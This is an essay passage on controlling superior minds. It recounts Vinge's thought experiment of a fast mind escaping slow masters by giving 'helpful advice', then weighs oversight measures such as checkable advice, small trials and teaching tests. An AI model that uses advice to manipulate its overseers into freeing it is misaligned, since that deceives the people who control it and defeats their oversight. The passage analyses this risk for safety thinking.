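A superior mind could be dangerous even if it differed from ours only in speed. Vinge asks us to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than we do. Over years of our own time, we could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would happen to set us free. While the masters spent an hour considering it, we would have 114 years to plan our next move. They might be able to understand every idea we had, but they wouldn't have time to examine them all.

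If we cannot understand some of a superior mind's ideas, we could not judge its reasons even with unlimited time. Vinge thought that the world of such minds might not even fit our ideas of good and evil, because those ideas assume separate, lasting individuals and such minds might copy themselves and merge. Roden finds a similar difficulty with posthumans. People could still judge what such minds did to them, though perhaps too late to change it.

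One precaution is to act on a superior mind's advice only when people can check it without trusting the adviser. This works for mathematics, where a program can check a proof, but no program can check a plan to reorganise an economy. A small trial of the plan would help only if its worst effects appeared early and on a small scale.

People could also ask the system to teach them, then test whether they make better decisions in new cases. The test would need an independent way to tell which decisions were better. In the grandmasters' puzzles, the right answer was whatever AlphaZero would have played, which was reasonable because AlphaZero had already beaten the strongest chess programs. A system that advised on war or economic policy would have no such record at first, and if its advice took decades to prove right or wrong, people would have to decide whether to follow it long before they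 could judge it.
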